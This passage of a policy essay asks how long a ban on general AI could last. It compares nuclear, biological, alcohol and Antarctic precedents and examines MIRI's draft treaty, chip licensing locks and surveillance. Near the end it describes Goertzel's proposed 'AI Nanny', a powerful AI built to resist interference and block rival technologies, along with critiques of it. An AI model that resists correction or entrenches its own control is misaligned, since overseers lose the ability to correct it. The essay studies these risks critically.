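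Biology has also become much cheaper without any country openly abandoning the ban. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall of about 1.8× a year. That is slower than the estimated 3× a year for AI training, but it continued for two decades. The cost of making biological weapons didn't necessarily fall as fast. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Making a weapon takes practical skills that people can't copy as a file, the way they can copy an AI model or a training method.

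The convention has kept biological weapons illegitimate and probably discouraged many governments from trying to build them. But it didn't prevent the Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments that administer the treaty, from running the largest biological weapons programme in history. The world could survive that because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. With general AI, building the system could itself cause the harm, so a twenty-year violation might do that harm even if the norm survived.

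### Which of these conditions general AI would share

| Condition | Nuclear use | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have seen the harm | Yes | Yes, from fallout | Rarely | Not on a large scale |
| Governments expect little gain | Often | Yes, for the United States | Usually | No |
| Others could retaliate | Yes, if they or their allies are strong enough | Yes, with their own tests | Yes, with other weapons | Only if they find out in time |
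| The line is clear | Yes | Except for tiny explosions | Defensive research blurs it | No |
| Others would notice a violation | At once | Usually | Perhaps not for years | Depends on the size of the project |

Photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped people understand what a nuclear war would mean. An AI ban would have to work before general AI had caused a comparable disaster. People can fear a disaster they haven't experienced. Nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but fallout from tests made the danger real to families who learned it was in their milk. A serious AI accident might help a ban by making the danger real in the same way. If the ban prevented such accidents, later generations would have to accept that the danger was real without having seen it.

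The bigger difference may be how much a country would expect to gain by breaking the norm. Governments can use nuclear weapons for deterrence without exploding them, so the nuclear taboo lets nine countries keep thousands of warheads and forbids only an act that most leaders have little reason to want. General AI would be useful every day, to companies as well as armies. A ban on it would have to depend heavily on people accepting Miotti's view that nobody could control it, whereas the weapons bans were supported by horror and the weapons' limited usefulness.

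Supporters of an AI ban could still copy some of what made the nuclear taboo strong. American officials once hoped to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, but they abandoned the idea in the 1970s, partly because of doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Tannenwald quotes, thought the decisive objection was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general. By the same reasoning, a ban on general AI should have few exemptions, even for research that looks harmless. But most proposals would leave people using capable AI at work and at home, which could make a slightly more general system seem ordinary. Dulles failed to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary, but AI may be easier to normalize because companies can sell it to a billion people.

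A taboo also needs time to form. Tannenwald thinks the slow spread of nuclear weapons gave the nuclear taboo time to take root, and that it had won out over other views by about 1960, fifteen years after Hiroshima. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, a model that first took 10^26 FLOP would fall to the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require permission in about eight years. Unless the ban slowed that progress, it would have to rely on inspections and punishment for years before a taboo could help, and by then far more people would be able to break it.

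## Bans on nuclear power and their reversal

Countries can also go without a technology for decades even when hardly anybody regards it as taboo. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts made this argument about AI in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023). His main example was the United States, which had almost stopped building nuclear power stations. Several other countries had banned nuclear power or were closing their reactors, but some have since reversed those policies.

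### Heninger's argument from American nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, kept adding rules until new nuclear plants cost too much to build, while the rest of the US economy carried on. Heninger suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

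Heninger's case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger estimates that with better regulation, nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. If a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear plants instead of coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would save very little money but would still prevent some deaths.

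Heninger's other examples include geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has held back even research, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which regulators rarely allow. Heninger argues that research doesn't simply move abroad when regulation stifles it, because most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities that are hard to replace. Countries that kept building reactors still used designs from before 1970. If AI is similar, algorithmic progress would slow a lot once money and talented people left the field.

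Heninger acknowledges that most of this evidence covers pauses of about fifty years, and considers it useful for thinking about a hundred-year pause but much less useful for a thousand-year one.

The American case also wasn't a national ban, and nuclear power may not have been very tempting. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) article attributes the failure of earlier nuclear revivals to construction delays, cost overruns, safety concerns and waste. If reactors would have been expensive even under better rules, Americans gave up less than Heninger thinks. Even the $16 billion is only about 4% of what they spend on electricity.

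One reader of *Muddling along* objected that a company can train and release an AI model within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, so politicians would find AI harder to restrict. A partial answer in Heninger's essay is that governments can't easily tell whether the promised profits from general AI are real or hype. That answer was stronger in 2023, when governments had seen less of what AI could do.

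### Italy's two referendums and its new law

Italy had four nuclear plants when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. In November 1987 Italians voted on three technical questions, one of which was whether the national government could choose a site for a plant when local authorities hadn't agreed on one. The anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each. Nobody had asked voters whether to close the existing plants, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last two closed in 1990.

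A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. This new accident led Italians to renew the ban in a referendum three months later, nearly 24 years after the first vote, with 94% of voters rejecting the government's plan. That figure overstates the opposition, because an Italian referendum of this kind counts only if more than half the electorate votes, so the side that expects to lose has a reason to stay at home. But turnout was about 55%, so just over half of the electorate voted against nuclear power.

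Giorgia Meloni's government approved another bill in October 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament* (2026). The Senate gave it final approval on 23 September 2026 by 81 votes to 51, as ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reported. The law gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, sites, safety and waste, but doesn't authorise any reactors.

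Italy's energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, has suggested that the first new plants could open in 2033 or 2034, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The country still has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, because none of the suitable areas will accept it. *Ritorno al nucleare* (Limoncelli, 2026) describes a debate over a possible new referendum. Even if the new plants open on time, Italy will have gone more than forty years without producing nuclear power.

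### Switzerland, Belgium, Taiwan, Denmark and Germany

| Country | Restriction | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Closed its plants after the 1987 referendum | Parliament approved a return in September 2026, but no reactors yet |
| Switzerland | Banned new plants after a 2017 referendum | Ban still in force, with a vote on lifting it in February 2027 |
| Belgium | Passed a law in 2003 banning new plants and closing old ones | Parliament repealed the phase-out in May 2025 |
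| Taiwan | Closed its last reactor in May 2025 | Began considering a restart the same year |
| Denmark | Excluded nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985 | Government began studying small reactors in 2025 |
| Germany | Decided in 2011 to close its plants | Closed the last three in April 2023 and is dismantling its plants |

The Swiss ban could be lifted next. In June 2026, parliament backed a government proposal to allow new plants (Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026)). An alliance of left-wing and centrist parties then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum (Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026)). The federal chancellery declared 78,922 valid, well above the 50,000 required (Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026)). The vote will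 be held on 28 February 2027 (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*). Voters can save the ban only because its supporters were still organised enough, nearly ten years later, to collect the signatures.

Belgium weakened its nuclear phase-out before repealing it. Its 2003 law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, but later governments let some run longer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belgium decided to keep two reactors open until 2035. Parliament later repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8.

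Taiwan's last reactor closed four days after the legislature voted to let old reactors run longer. In a referendum that August, about 74% of voters supported restarting the plant if regulators found it safe, but they made up less than the required quarter of the electorate. Denmark had less to give up by banning nuclear power because it has never had a nuclear power station.

Germany changed course twice before it completed its exit from nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided on a slow phase-out, Angela Merkel's government relaxed it in 2010, and Merkel reversed that decision a year later, after Fukushima. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called the exit a mistake, but returning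 to nuclear power would require rebuilding much of what the operators have taken apart. Belgium and Taiwan reconsidered while they still had reactors that might be usable.

### Energy prices, climate policy and data centres

Meloni's government justified its bill by citing climate targets, rising demand for electricity, and the risks of depending on imported energy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The energy crisis that followed the invasion explains the timing of the change in Europe better than climate policy alone. Switzerland banned new plants and Germany closed its last ones when both already had targets for cutting emissions.

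In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up nearly a fifth of the world's oil shipments. *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End* (Heinberg, 2026) describes world leaders as suddenly desperate for alternatives. The crisis may have won nuclear power more votes, but it can't have started the change, because Belgium had already repealed its phase-out and Meloni's cabinet had approved its bill.

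Data centres matter more in the United States than in Italy. The Carnegie Endowment article attributes much of the new American interest in nuclear power to technology companies looking for electricity for AI. The Italian government mentions data centres as one of several sources of future electricity demand.

Many Italians are still afraid of nuclear power. In a June 2026 Youtrend survey, reported in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*, 47% feared radioactive waste and 42% feared accidents, while 46% valued the energy independence that nuclear power could bring. So a ban can lose support while people are still afraid, if they come to want the benefits more. An AI ban could weaken in the same way during a recession or a war, when general AI might seem worth the risk.

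### Whether the voters changed or their minds did

Support for a ban can fall because older supporters die and young people who don't share their fears reach voting age, or because people of all ages change their minds. Several Italian surveys seem to fit the first explanation. One by the research centre Futuri Probabili and the Olitec foundation found that 59% of Italians favoured nuclear power, compared with 64% of those aged 18 to 24 and 65% of those aged 25 to 34, according to Secolo d'Italia's *Altro che il “no grazie” dei comunisti* (2026). A survey for two energy companies found that support was highest among people aged 18 to 44 and that people who had lived through Chernobyl were more opposed (Política Argentina, *Energía nuclear en Italia*, 2026).

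Support for a return to nuclear power varied unevenly with age in an April 2026 poll, Istituto Ixè's *Osservatorio Politico* (2026). From the youngest of five age groups to the oldest, support was 65%, 50%, 69%, 60% and 56%. The oldest group was less likely than the youngest to support a return but no more likely to oppose it, because 11% of the oldest were undecided. Support differed much more between men (77%) and women (45%) than between any two age groups.

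Istituto Ixè also found that support had risen from 53% in 2023 to 60% in 2026. Just over 1% of Italian adults die each year and a similar number of people turn 18, so new adults replaced about 4% of the electorate in those three years. Even if everyone who died had opposed nuclear power and every new adult supported it, this turnover would have raised support by only about four points. The actual gap between the youngest and oldest groups was nine points, so turnover would have raised support by less than half a point. Unless the rise was mostly sampling error, many Italians who were already adults in 2023 must have changed their minds.

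Generational turnover has more effect over longer periods. Polls by the state-owned VTsIOM found that support among Russians for building and using nuclear plants rose from 14% in 1990 to 78% in 2026 (Goble, 2026, *On 40th Anniversary of Chernobyl Disaster, Nearly 80 Percent of Russians Prepared*). Roughly 60% of today's Russian adults were children in 1990 or not yet born. If all of them supported nuclear power and older people still felt as they had in 1990, support would be about 66%. The actual figure is higher, so some older people must have changed their minds too, although answers to a state pollster about a state-owned industry deserve some caution.

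Poll results on nuclear power vary with the question asked and who paid for the poll, just as the surveys on nuclear weapons varied with the scenario. In a 2024 Ipsos poll for environmental groups, 75% of Italians agreed that nuclear power wasn't a viable solution because it was too dangerous and not cost-effective (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nuclear, Legambiente*). Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. Even then, a gap between age groups doesn't prove that generations differ permanently, because young people may become more cautious with age.

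### What each explanation predicts for an AI ban

Suppose 80% of adults support an AI ban when it begins, but only 40% of those who grow up under it do, and nobody ever changes their mind. If new adults replace 1.25% of the electorate each year, support falls by half a percentage point a year and takes sixty years to reach 50%. Heninger thinks any lasting institution must persuade the next generation to keep it. Campaigners for the ban would have decades to do that, and could see the problem coming in surveys of young people.

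If people of all ages instead change their minds as fast as Italians did between 2023 and 2026, support for the ban falls from 80% to 50% in about 13 years. Many of the politicians who passed it would still be in office. Polls taken when the ban began wouldn't help much in predicting this, because an unforeseen war or economic crisis might cause the fall. But opinion can also move back toward a ban, as it did in Italy after Fukushima, and a serious AI accident might have the same effect.

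The nuclear cases suggest that people changing their minds is a more urgent danger to a ban than generational turnover, which is slow. An AI ban might be more vulnerable to this than the nuclear bans were, because its first supporters might not have lived through an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. If their support rested on arguments instead, they could teach those arguments to their children, which would make generational turnover less of a problem. But new evidence that general AI was safe could persuade both generations.

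### Where the comparison with AI fails

New nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, according to AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, so a country that repeals its ban can change its mind again before any reactor starts. If it builds a reactor and regrets it, it can close the reactor, though it will still have the waste. It couldn't shut down an uncontrollable general AI, and a country that had kept its data centres might build one much sooner than a reactor.

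Reactors are also much harder to copy than software. Someone who obtained the plans would still need fuel, a site, skilled builders and perhaps €3 billion to €6 billion, even for a small 300-megawatt reactor. Heninger accepts that AI is different because a trained model can spread as a file, but thinks regulators could still control the supply of advanced chips.

Italy could also do without nuclear plants of its own partly because it bought electricity from neighbours that had them, such as France. If a country had general AI, its neighbours might be able to buy access, but they would also have to worry about what the AI could do to their armed forces and companies.

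## Ways to make a ban harder to undo

People may change their minds about a ban, as Italians did about nuclear power. Campaigners can't prevent that, but they can try to make the ban harder to repeal or leave. Legal, technical and social devices for doing this are known as entrenchment. Americans tried the strongest legal kind when they wrote a ban on alcohol into their constitution, but it lasted less than fourteen years.

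### Alcohol prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" from January 1920. Repeal needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the 48 states, so any 13 states could block it. The 13 least populous states together had less than 5% of the population (Kyvig, *Repealing National Prohibition*, 1979). Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who helped write the amendment, thought repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Even President Harding, who drank alcohol himself, expected the ban to be permanent.

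The Eighteenth Amendment made prohibition hard to repeal, but it didn't ensure enforcement. Fewer than half the states funded their own enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023). Federal agents were badly paid, and some took bribes. People brewed at home or obtained "medicinal" liquor. When the authorities turned to violent raids and wiretaps, public support fell further. Then the Depression made the lost tax revenue hard to ignore, and Franklin Roosevelt campaigned for repeal in 1932.

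Repeal was quick once opinion in Congress had shifted. In early 1932, only 187 members of the House voted for a measure against prohibition. That December, a month after Roosevelt's landslide, 272 voted for repeal, six short of two-thirds, and many who voted no were about to leave office. Both houses passed the repeal amendment in February 1933. Kyvig found that of the 19 senators who had also voted on prohibition in 1917, 13 switched from supporting it to opposing it.

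Supporters of repeal also bypassed the state legislatures, where rural districts that favoured prohibition were overrepresented. Congress sent the new amendment to specially elected state conventions, a method it had never used before, and enough of them had ratified it by 5 December 1933. Time's *Humming Bird to Mars* reported that Sheppard's own state voted for repeal by a majority of 114,000.

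Prohibition might have lasted almost as long if it had been an ordinary law. Repeal had no majority in the House until December 1932, and President Hoover, who could have vetoed a repeal law, stayed in office until March 1933. The need for larger majorities therefore delayed repeal by a year at most. Putting Prohibition in the Constitution may have delayed repeal more by discouraging people who opposed the ban. When a group of businessmen and politicians met in December 1927 to plan a campaign for repeal, most observers thought they were wasting their time.

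Congress also loosened prohibition before it ended. The constitution banned "intoxicating" liquors without defining the term, and an ordinary law had set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. In March 1933 Congress raised the limit to 3.2% for beer and light wine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 3* (2023). Legislators could weaken a constitutional ban on superintelligence in the same way if an ordinary law defined "superintelligence".

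### The withdrawal terms in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty would let a member leave on the same "supreme interests" grounds as the ABM Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of six. Scher and colleagues also add conditions that go beyond any they found in earlier treaties.

During those twelve months, the departing country would have to show that it could not build or run dangerous AI after it left. It would have to hand over every chip cluster large enough to need monitoring and its equipment for making advanced chips, or disable them permanently under supervision. After leaving, it would still face what the draft calls "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Other countries would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but could go on to sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

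A country that obeyed these terms would gain very little by leaving, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to spend its last year in the treaty dismantling the data centres it needed. The terms might still give other countries a warning, because a refusal to give up the chips would reveal the government's intentions before the year was over. Those countries would then have to decide whether to attack.

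North Korea is the precedent for punishing a country that has already left a treaty. It announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions didn't stop its nuclear program. The United States or China would be far harder to punish.

They also describe stronger measures that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Or both countries could put their most important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. Neither measure would depend on the departing country's cooperation. But a switch would also let China turn off American AI services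 during a dispute over Taiwan, and hackers would try to take control of it.

### The Antarctic mining ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1988 governments agreed on a convention to allow regulated mining in Antarctica. Australia and France then refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the countries that run the Antarctic Treaty system signed a protocol banning mining instead. The ban came into force in 1998. It has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. Until 2048, the countries with voting rights can change it only by unanimous agreement. After that, changing it becomes slightly easier, but all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991 must still ratify any change. Countries also can't lift the ban without a binding system for regulating mining.

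Giving so many countries a veto makes a ban very hard to undo. If each of the 26 were 90% likely to accept mining and they decided independently, there would be only a 6% chance that all of them accepted it. But a veto over changes doesn't stop a country from leaving. If an AI treaty had 26 members and an ordinary exit clause, and each member had an independent 1% chance of leaving, there would be a 23% chance of losing at least one. The Antarctic protocol partly avoids this problem because members can leave only if they adopt a change to the mining ban after 2048 and the change then fails to take effect within three years.

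The Antarctic rule also hasn't faced much pressure, because nobody has found a deposit there worth the cost of mining through ice, thousands of miles from the nearest customer. The rule is good evidence that governments will accept a nearly unchangeable ban on something they don't yet want, but general AI companies already have investors and customers.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) began in 1970 with a 25-year term. Its members agreed to make it permanent in May 1995, without a vote. In return, countries without nuclear weapons got commitments that included finishing a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. But they could no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Many of them have complained about slow disarmament ever since. A permanent AI ban could cause similar resentment if the United States and China kept most of the world's AI chips.

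The 1995 decision also kept the NPT's exit clause, which requires only three months' notice, and North Korea used it eight years later. People still generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, according to the annotated draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the weapons without ever joining. The NPT could survive those failures because other countries continued to hold back when one more acquired nuclear weapons. But the annotations compare the danger of a single superintelligence built by a country outside the ban to that of a large nuclear war.

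MIRI's researchers would make their treaty hard to amend too. In Scher and colleagues' version, both the United States and China would have to agree to an amendment, at least while they were the only members of the executive council. In the website's version, a single member could block an amendment, but a simple majority of the council could raise or lower the compute limits. The promise never to build superintelligence could stay in place while the council raised the limits a little every year, much as Congress redefined beer. The treaty could instead let a majority lower the limits but require unanimity to raise them.

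### Trade penalties and tightening schedules

The Montreal Protocol shows how governments can keep tightening a treaty. In 1987 they agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 they decided to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. A two-thirds vote, with majorities among both richer and poorer countries, is enough to speed up the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers. The new dates then bind every member, without each parliament having to ratify them. Members can't opt out the way Norway opted out of the whaling moratorium.

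Trade restrictions and money both helped bring countries into the protocol. A fund set up in the early 1990s pays developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and by 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. MIRI's treaty would also combine trade restrictions with incentives. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that join.

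The Montreal Protocol had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in a ban on general AI. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could sell the chemicals that replaced them, so tighter limits increased demand for those replacements. NVIDIA would have no such reason to welcome a lower limit on AI training. The damage from violations of the protocol could also be repaired. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was producing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell within a few years, and the ozone layer could continue to recover.

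The voting rule would be easier to copy than the economics, if the United States and China agreed to let other countries outvote them. They might agree more readily if the majority could only tighten the limits, since neither would fear a vote that let its rival train a larger model. But a country that repeatedly lost such votes would have more and more reason to leave.

### Control over chips

A government can ignore a legal duty more easily than it can get around a chip that won't run without permission. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett recommends building location checks into new AI chips. A chip would not work unless its location was verified, because otherwise its owner could hide it by switching the check off. Scher and colleagues go further and suggest chips that need licences regularly renewed by several governments. If a country left the treaty, the others could stop renewing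 its licences. If licences lasted 90 days, for example, the country's data centres that used these chips would stop working within three months.

Such a scheme is possible because only a few companies make advanced chips, so governments could require the locks at a few factories. Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated by restricting exports of the machines that make the chips. The Dutch government has set a precedent by never letting ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Under the website's version of the treaty, officials deciding whether to approve a transfer of chipmaking equipment to a member would consider how likely that member was to leave.

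The locks aren't ready. Barnett says methods for monitoring how chips are used must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Existing chips don't have the locks, and Scher and colleagues don't think tracking added through a software update would stop a determined government. Barnett also worries that governments that expect a ban will stockpile chips.

Chipmaking might not stay concentrated over several decades. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, which is reassuring for a twenty-year ban but less so for a permanent one. Export controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own machines. Because most of the current supply chain is in the United States and countries friendly to it, China might think licensing would stop it from leaving the ban but do little to stop the United States.

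### Professional stigma

Researchers could also make a ban harder to abandon by refusing to work on general AI. A new president can revoke an order in a day, but can't make a profession respect work that it considers shameful. The leading companies' research depends on so few people that a project would slow down if most of them refused. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues mention the idea of extending the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

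A profession can condemn one of its members almost unanimously, as scientists did after He Jiankui created gene-edited babies. But a profession's refusal to take part is less effective when a government needs only a few volunteers. The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980, yet some states have found doctors willing to help. If AI did more of the research, a project would need fewer people, which could weaken the effect of stigma further.

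Stigma would be more useful if it led people inside a secret project to report it. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from speaking, and offer asylum to them and their families. A 1992 American law made a similar offer to Soviet scientists, with up to 750 visas. But insiders can take a long time to come forward. Vladimir Pasechnik didn't reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme until 17 years after his country had signed the ban on such weapons.

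### The argument that a long ban needs a police state

The amount of surveillance a ban requires depends on how much equipment a violator needs. Inspectors can watch data centres if a dangerous model takes thousands of chips to train, but they would have to watch people's homes if an ordinary computer were enough. Matthew Barnett expects that an ordinary computer will eventually be enough, and argues that keeping a pause going for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state.

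Barnett compares the problem to tax havens. Most governments would benefit if every country taxed capital at a reasonable rate, but some countries tax it very little to attract money from the rest. Tax havens have survived repeated attempts to stop them. The reward for developing general AI could be much larger, perhaps enough to make one country richer than all the others combined within a decade. Better algorithms often come from small teams who share their ideas online, so preventing such advances would mean policing what people write to one another.

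To show what this could involve, Barnett cites a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about technologies so dangerous that almost anyone could use them to destroy civilisation. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that constantly transmit. AI flags suspicious behaviour to an official, who can watch the video, question the wearer or send the police. Barnett fears that such a system would damage a society long after it ended, and points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification. Barnett isn't certain that a ban would lead to this, and would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

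Jeffrey Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer than ordinary regulation, because it too would have to persuade each new generation to keep it. A police state won't last if even its elite stop believing in it. East Germany, for example, lasted 41 years despite having one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history.

Prohibition also supports Heninger on this point, since raids and wiretaps made Americans less willing to support the law. But persuasion has a limit, because a single unpersuaded person might be enough to end a ban on general AI if training became cheap, whereas a ban on alcohol can survive even if some people remain unpersuaded. Barnett's conclusion is hard to avoid if algorithms keep improving until a home computer can train general AI. If controls on research and chips prevent that, ordinary inspections could keep working.

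Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their treaty, but think a race to build superintelligence would threaten freedom more. A private company might win, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the superintelligence. This is a reason to prefer their treaty to an unrestricted race, but it doesn't show how intrusive the treaty would become by its fiftieth year.

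### Using AI to enforce the ban

Some researchers have considered using AI to enforce a ban. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested building an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited general AI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to reach a good singularity. The singularity is the point at which AI might start improving too fast for people to predict the result. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), the Nanny has surveillance powers and is slightly more intelligent than people. It could delay the singularity or prevent it forever. According to *Nanny AI*, it would block any technology that might hinder it, and could hand over control to another AI at a set time.

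Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later concluded that AI might be able to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI could keep many exact copies of its goals, compare them and correct any that had changed. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how leaders might set this up by writing a constitution, giving a general AI the goal of enforcing it, and then giving that AI enough power to do so. Of the measures proposed for an AI ban, this one comes closest to reducing the ban's yearly chance of failure to zero.

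A ban might forbid the AI meant to enforce it. An AI that is slightly more intelligent than people at everything would count as superintelligence under most definitions. If it could enforce a ban against an unwilling army, it would also be illegal under the British bill, which covers systems that can neutralise the armed forces. Its creators would have to get it right, because it would be designed to resist interference. *Nanny AI* describes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence.

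If people had solved those problems, a conditional ban would be close to meeting its condition, and they could consider lifting it. The Nanny would mainly appeal to people who wanted to prevent even safe superintelligence, but they would first have to build something very like superintelligence. Any mistake in the Nanny's constitution could last as long as the ban.

Permitted tools could do some of the work without these risks, for example by looking for data centres in satellite images or checking records of how chips have been used. People would still decide how to respond, which makes the tools much safer than a Nanny but also means that a government that had lost interest in the ban could ignore their findings.

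### Whether a rigid ban would break

Entrenching a ban more firmly leaves its opponents fewer ways to change it without ending it. Senator John Blaine, who introduced the amendment to repeal US alcohol prohibition, called the ban an "inflexible police regulation" that might suit a town. His committee's version would have ended national prohibition but let Congress ban saloons. The main campaign group for repeal said it would rather keep the Eighteenth Amendment than accept that compromise, and the Senate removed the saloon clause by 33 votes to 32. Both presidential candidates had spoken against the return of the saloon, but the new amendment gave Congress no specific power to prevent it.

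Rigid law wasn't the only reason prohibition failed. Congress could have legalised weak beer years earlier by changing the ordinary law that defined intoxicating liquor, but it waited until it had already sent the repeal amendment to the states. An earlier concession might have satisfied some voters, or it might have encouraged them to demand stronger drink. Research on how long constitutions last suggests that flexibility helps them survive.

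A ban on general AI would leave less room for compromise than bans on alcohol did. Allowing weak beer was fairly harmless, but nobody knows how to identify a version of general AI that is weak enough to be safe. Governments could loosen the rules for medical models, or for uses of existing AI, without raising the general training limit. They would still need to lower that limit as algorithms improved, so the ban would feel stricter to developers even if its purpose never changed.

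A conditional ban would at least give its opponents something to work for besides repeal. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after safety researchers had built a record of success over several years and countries had set up a cautious, internationally monitored project. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A frightened government might leave the treaty if its only other choice were to obey, but if the treaty also allowed a joint project, the government might first propose one to its rival.
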